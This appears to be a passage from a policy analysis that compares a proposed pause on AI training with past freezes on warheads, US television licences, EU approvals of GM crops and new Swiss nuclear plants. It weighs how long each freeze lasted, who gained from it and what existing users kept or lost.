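The lesson from arms freezes that best applies to AI is that existing systems need paid upkeep. Old warheads remained dependable because the government paid thousands of skilled people to maintain them, even though the warheads earned no money. AI companies pay for repairs out of their sales, so a training-only pause meant to last years would need rules on who maintains the models people still use, and perhaps some public money.

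Maintaining AI models should take less work than maintaining warheads in one respect. Engineers have to service every warhead, but they can fix a model once and copy the new weights to every server. But people anywhere can search for ways to misuse a public model, while nobody outside the military can tinker with a warhead.

Countries also shifted their effort to whatever the rules didn't limit, from battleships to cruisers and from launchers to warheads. During an AI pause, developers would probably shift theirs to harnesses, inference chips and small training runs. The naval powers took eight years to close the cruiser loophole. Parties to an AI agreement would have to close loopholes much sooner, because software changes much faster than ships.

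All three freezes outlasted their original terms. The battleship holiday grew from ten years to 15, the launcher freeze continued after its five years, and a temporary halt to tests has now lasted 34 years. These are three of the more durable examples, so they don't show that most freezes last. But any estimate of what users would lose in a short pause should allow for an extension. If progress would otherwise have been steady, users miss 2.25 times as much improvement when a pause lasts one and a half times as long as planned.

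The comparison is weakest on what users would lose. If two rival navies both stop building battleships, each is about as safe as before and saves money. A hospital that wants a more accurate model gains nothing from knowing that other hospitals can't have one either. Weapons also have no paying customers who use them all day and notice their limits. The arms freezes are therefore much better evidence about what armies would lose from a worldwide pause than about what businesses and the public would.

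The freezes also applied to few owners. Five countries signed the Washington treaty and two signed SALT I, and no private company could own a battleship or a missile silo. AI has far more developers, and anyone with a copy of an open-weight model is an owner too. Ships and silos were large enough to count, but a model's weights fit on a few disks. Chips are AI's closest equivalent to silos, but counting them doesn't show what they are computing.

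## Compare with civilian freezes that left existing services running

Civilian freezes are better evidence than arms freezes of how a pause affects people who pay for a service and use it every day. The United States stopped licensing new television stations in 1948, the European Union stopped approving new genetically modified crops in the late 1990s, and Switzerland has banned new nuclear power stations since 2018. In each case, people could keep using what they already had.

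### The American freeze on television licences

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, stopped granting permits for new television stations on September 30, 1948, according to Broadcasting Telecasting (1951). Some stations were so close together that their signals interfered, and the 12 channels in use could not hold the about 700 waiting applicants. Companies that already had permits could finish building, which eventually brought the total to 108 stations.

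The FCC expected the freeze to last a few months, but it lasted three and a half years, as *Time* reported when it ended. Officials and manufacturers argued about colour television and where to find more channels, and the Korean War made materials scarce. In January 1951 the FCC's chairman still hoped to license new stations before the freeze's third anniversary that September. The FCC's *Sixth Report and Order* ended the freeze in April 1952. If "a few months" meant six, the freeze lasted seven times as long as expected. If an AI pause overran by the same factor and progress would otherwise have been steady, its users would be seven times as far behind as they expected.

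People who lived near a station were well served. The number of American homes with a television rose from about one million at the start of 1949 to about 15 million three years later, even though no new station licences were issued.

Station owners did well too. A station costs about as much to run for ten thousand viewers as for a million, so many had lost money at first. Television Digest (1951) cites official figures showing that 54 stations, about half, made a profit in 1950, though a broadcasters' association put the share nearer 35%. By September 1951 even stations in smaller towns were reporting profits, and Television Digest said nearly all might be profitable that year. Audiences would have grown without the freeze, but the owners would have shared them with many new competitors.

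The FCC then let existing stations raise their transmitting power for the rest of the freeze. Commissioner Robert Jones dissented, partly because "the first to benefit are the existing stations", according to Television Digest. An AI regulator could expect the same complaint about maintenance training, since only companies that already have a model would benefit from permission to maintain one.

Meanwhile, about half the country had no television. Denver and Portland, Oregon, had no station, and Pittsburgh had only one. Some hill towns ran cables from a tall shared aerial to people's houses, which is how cable television began. This got more out of distant stations without a new licence, much as a better harness gets more out of an existing model.

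The 1952 order made room for 2,053 stations in 1,291 communities. It opened a new band of frequencies, called UHF, and reserved channels for education, according to TV Technology's *Fifty Years Of UHF TV*. By 1955 there were about 400 stations. But most of the sets people had bought during the freeze could not receive UHF without an adapter, so the older stations kept much of their advantage. One UHF station in Providence, Rhode Island, lost about $11,000 a month and closed after 15 months. An AI company could keep a similar lead after a long pause if its customers had spent those years building software around its model.

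### The European halt on new GM crops

Genetically modified (GM) crops are plants whose DNA scientists have altered, for example to make them resist insects or survive weedkiller. Companies needed approval to sell each new variety in the EU. No law imposed the halt in approvals. According to InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental agreements, five member states, the European Commission or both kept applications from reaching a decision. Howse and Horn (2009), in *European Communities*, call the halt a political decision to wait until the EU had agreed on stricter rules.

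The countries that later complained dated the halt in approvals from October 1998, according to ASIL's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*. The panel that heard their case dated it from June 1999. Approvals resumed in May 2004, so the halt lasted about five or five and a half years, depending on the start date.

GM products that the EU had already approved stayed legal under EU law. European farmers could keep feeding their animals a GM soybean approved in 1996. MON 810, an insect-resistant corn approved in 1998, was still the only GM crop that EU farmers grew commercially 25 years later. But several member states banned approved products within their borders, so existing users weren't protected everywhere.

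American farmers kept adopting new varieties, and GM corn grew from about a quarter of the country's corn land in 2000 to nearly half in 2004. The new varieties hurt exports even of corn that the EU allowed, because grain from many farms is mixed in silos and ships. If a cargo might contain one unapproved variety, European buyers could not safely accept any of it, so farmers who grew only approved corn lost the market too.

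The Congressional Research Service's *Agricultural Biotechnology* reports that the halt cost American corn growers some $300 million a year in exports to the EU. Over five years that would be $1.5 billion, or roughly 6% of U.S. corn export earnings. Argentina held back varieties the EU had not approved and kept selling corn there.

The $300 million is only a rough guide, because it depends on how much Europe would otherwise have bought, which varies greatly from year to year. S&P Global's *US exports record corn shipments to EU* (2025) reports that the US shipped 2.7 million tonnes of corn to the EU in the first 27 weeks of the 2024–25 season, 87 times the 30,981 tonnes shipped in the same weeks a year earlier.

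Europe's own losses are harder to count. Its buyers could get corn elsewhere, but some development work eventually went abroad. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina, citing a lack of acceptance in Europe.

This is the closest precedent for the US-only pause, in which foreign AI developers would keep training. The corn trade shows how an approved product can become hard to buy when other countries adopt newer ones. American companies could have a similar problem if foreign suppliers designed their software for newer models and stopped testing it with the paused ones. AI users would have one advantage over the corn buyers, because nobody can accidentally mix an unapproved model into a pinned version.

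The United States, Canada and Argentina took their complaint to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which rules on trade disputes, in August 2003. A WTO panel reported in September 2006, more than two years after approvals had resumed. It found undue delay in the general halt and in the handling of 24 of the 27 products at issue, according to USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*. It rejected the other claims about the general halt. CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's defacto GM moratorium* adds that the panel did not decide whether GM products were safe and left the EU free to assess their risks.

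The EU lost because it had left applications undecided. A government that paused AI training by law, with stated reasons and a procedure for ending the pause, would avoid that fault, although different trade rules would apply to AI services. The ruling also did little for the exporters. The panel recommended no action on the general halt because the EU had approved a product in the meantime, according to the Oakland Institute's *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations*.

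EU approvals of GM products resumed slowly. The WTO (2010) reported that the EU had authorised 34 since the panel's creation, fewer than five a year, and the United States complained that there had been none since that August. The earlier estimates of what users would lose after an AI pause assume that progress resumes at its old speed. It might resume more slowly if a regulator had to approve each large training run.

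According to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, the United States told the panel that the European halt had contributed to decisions by some developing countries to restrict GM trade and research. The United States was making a complaint and had an interest in making the damage sound large, but its claim does suggest that a freeze in a big market can spread, which might encourage supporters of a one-sided AI pause. The halt did not spread to the main exporters of GM crops, which would be the equivalent of China's AI developers.

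### Switzerland's ban on new nuclear power stations

After the 2011 Fukushima accident, the Swiss government decided to phase out nuclear power. In 2017, 58% of voters approved an energy law that banned new plants, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland edges toward lifting ban on new nuclear plants*. World Nuclear News' *Switzerland moves to remove ban on new reactors* dates the ban from January 1, 2018, and notes that existing reactors may run as long as they are safe.

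The ban also limits what owners can do to those reactors. *Indirekter Gegenvorschlag (Änderung des Kernenergiegesetzes) zur Volksinitiative «Jederzeit Strom für alle»* (2024), a report from the Swiss energy ministry (UVEK), explains that the government may not grant a framework licence for a new plant or for changes to an old one. This licence is the government's basic permission for a plant. Owners can still make repairs and upgrades that don't need one. A middle pause on AI would similarly divide maintenance from new development.

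An owner who is allowed to keep a plant running may still close it. The utility BKW closed its Mühleberg reactor in 2019 because it did not expect further investment to be profitable. The four remaining reactors supply about 30% of Switzerland's electricity, and the oldest began operating in 1969. The Gösgen plant was out of service for ten months until March 2026. Jochen Markard, who co-wrote a report on the future of Swiss nuclear power, says in *Checking in with… Jochen Markard* that the country can rely on the European grid when a plant fails.

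Old nuclear plants can be worth keeping. *Wirtschaftlichkeit des Langzeitbetriebs der Kernkraftwerke Gösgen und Leibstadt* (Ilieva, Zähringer and colleagues, 2026) examines the cost of running Switzerland's two largest nuclear plants for 80 years instead of 60. It finds no technical obstacle and estimates the extra investment at about 1 billion Swiss francs per plant. Estimates for a new plant range from 15 billion to 25 billion francs.

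But the owners would have to start investing at least ten years before a plant turned 60, without knowing whether a later government would close it early. The table shows the electricity price, in francs per megawatt-hour, that would cover the costs of continuing to operate.

| Years of operation after 60 | Gösgen | Leibstadt |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46 | 44 |
| 10 | 57 | 52 |
| 5 | 76 | 67 |
| 2 | 134 | 104 |

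Buyers were paying between 60 and 80 francs for electricity delivered over the next few years. At those prices, 20 more years of operation would easily be profitable, but two would not. An AI company might similarly cut back on maintaining a paused model if it thought the government would soon restrict inference too. Supporters of a training-only pause who hope to keep open the option of restricting inference later would therefore make it harder to promise that existing services will continue.

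The evidence on lost skills and suppliers is weaker. Nuklearforum Schweiz's *Lehre, Forschung und Nachwuchs in der Schweizer Kernenergie* (2019) reported that plants had more trouble recruiting staff, partly because young people wrongly assumed that the plants would soon close. It also predicted that the supply of trained German workers would shrink quickly once Germany shut its last reactor. Nuklearforum Schweiz promotes nuclear power, so it has an interest in blaming the ban. The plants' owners call shortages of skilled staff and suppliers a high risk, but Ilieva and colleagues did not examine that risk. Switzerland had not opened a plant since 1984, so some of the skills needed to build one must have disappeared long before 2018.

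Pressure to reverse the ban grew when the alternatives got worse. The original plan relied on gas-fired power stations and imported electricity to fill gaps while renewable energy expanded. Then Switzerland committed to net-zero emissions by 2050, which largely ruled out gas, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine made imports look less secure. In 2024 the government proposed to lift the ban. A long AI pause could likewise become more harmful over time, for instance if a new disease appeared that a better model might have helped treat.

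On June 18, 2026, Switzerland's parliament voted to lift the ban on new nuclear plants, according to News.at's *Schweizer Parlament hebt AKW-Neubauverbot auf* (2026). Opponents then submitted 131,793 signatures against the change, and voters will decide on February 28, 2027. Swissinfo's *Switzerland to vote on nuclear power in February 2027* lists the Greens, the Social Democrats and the Liberal Greens among the parties opposed.

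Lifting the ban may change little. Nuclear Engineering International's *Switzerland moves to lift nuclear ban* reports that Axpo, which operates 60% of Swiss nuclear capacity, does not plan to build a new plant. The campaign Nein zu neuen AKW's *Abstimmung am 28. Februar 2027* (2026) quotes BKW's head of production calling new plants unrealistic under present conditions. Markard expects no new plant before 2050 even if everything goes well.

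The ban has probably had almost no effect on Swiss customers so far, since no plant it stopped could have opened by now. AI customers would notice a freeze much sooner because companies release new models every few months.

### Who gained, and what ended each freeze

| | Television licences, US | New GM crops, EU | New nuclear plants, Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended length | A few months | Until stricter rules were ready | No end date |
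| Actual length | 3½ years | 5 to 5½ years | Almost 9 years so far |
| Who gained | Existing stations | Sellers of approved varieties, Argentine exporters | No clear winner |
| Existing users | Kept their service | Kept approved products, except under national bans | Kept their electricity, with imports during outages |
| What ended it | A new channel plan | New rules, under trade pressure | Voters may end it in 2027 |

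The television and GM freezes ended after officials finished the work they were waiting for. That work was difficult, but engineers knew how to measure interference between stations, and it was clear when a law had passed. Researchers don't yet agree on how to show that a stronger AI model is safe, so the open-ended AI pause could easily last longer than the television freeze, even if everyone worked hard to end it.

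The television freeze is the clearest warning that a worldwide AI pause would favor established companies. Those with finished frontier models could keep selling them, while a newcomer could not train its first. The established companies would gain less than Pittsburgh's only television station did, because several developers have models of similar quality and customers can also run open-weight ones. Television stations could also grow just by adding viewers, which they kept doing during the freeze, whereas AI companies' growth depends partly on new models.

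### How fast the frozen technology was improving

The comparison with AI is weakest here, because the older services in these freezes were nearly as good as new ones. In 1952, a television station that had opened before the freeze broadcast the same 525-line black-and-white picture as a new station. Corn yields typically rise by 1% or 2% a year, so a farmer who fell five years behind would lose at most about 10%. A Swiss household can't tell whether its electricity came from a reactor built in 1969 or one built last year.

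AI has changed far more over the same lengths of time. The television freeze lasted three and a half years, and that long before December 2026, the best model available to the public was GPT-4. Five years before December 2026, it was a version of GPT-3, which wrote fluent text but was unreliable at almost any task with several steps. Nine years before, OpenAI had not yet released its first GPT model. Customers who had stayed on GPT-4 would still have a useful chatbot, but they could not give it a day's programming work and expect it to finish. Progress may slow by itself over the next few years, but it would have to slow enormously before missing five years of it mattered as little as missing five years of corn breeding.

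These freezes are therefore good evidence that governments can keep an existing service running, but poor evidence of how much people lose when it stops improving. They also left different people waiting than an AI pause would. A family in Denver had no television in 1950 because the nearest station was too far away, whereas a company can offer a paused model to anyone with an internet connection. An AI pause would mostly affect people who need something no existing model can do, wherever they live.
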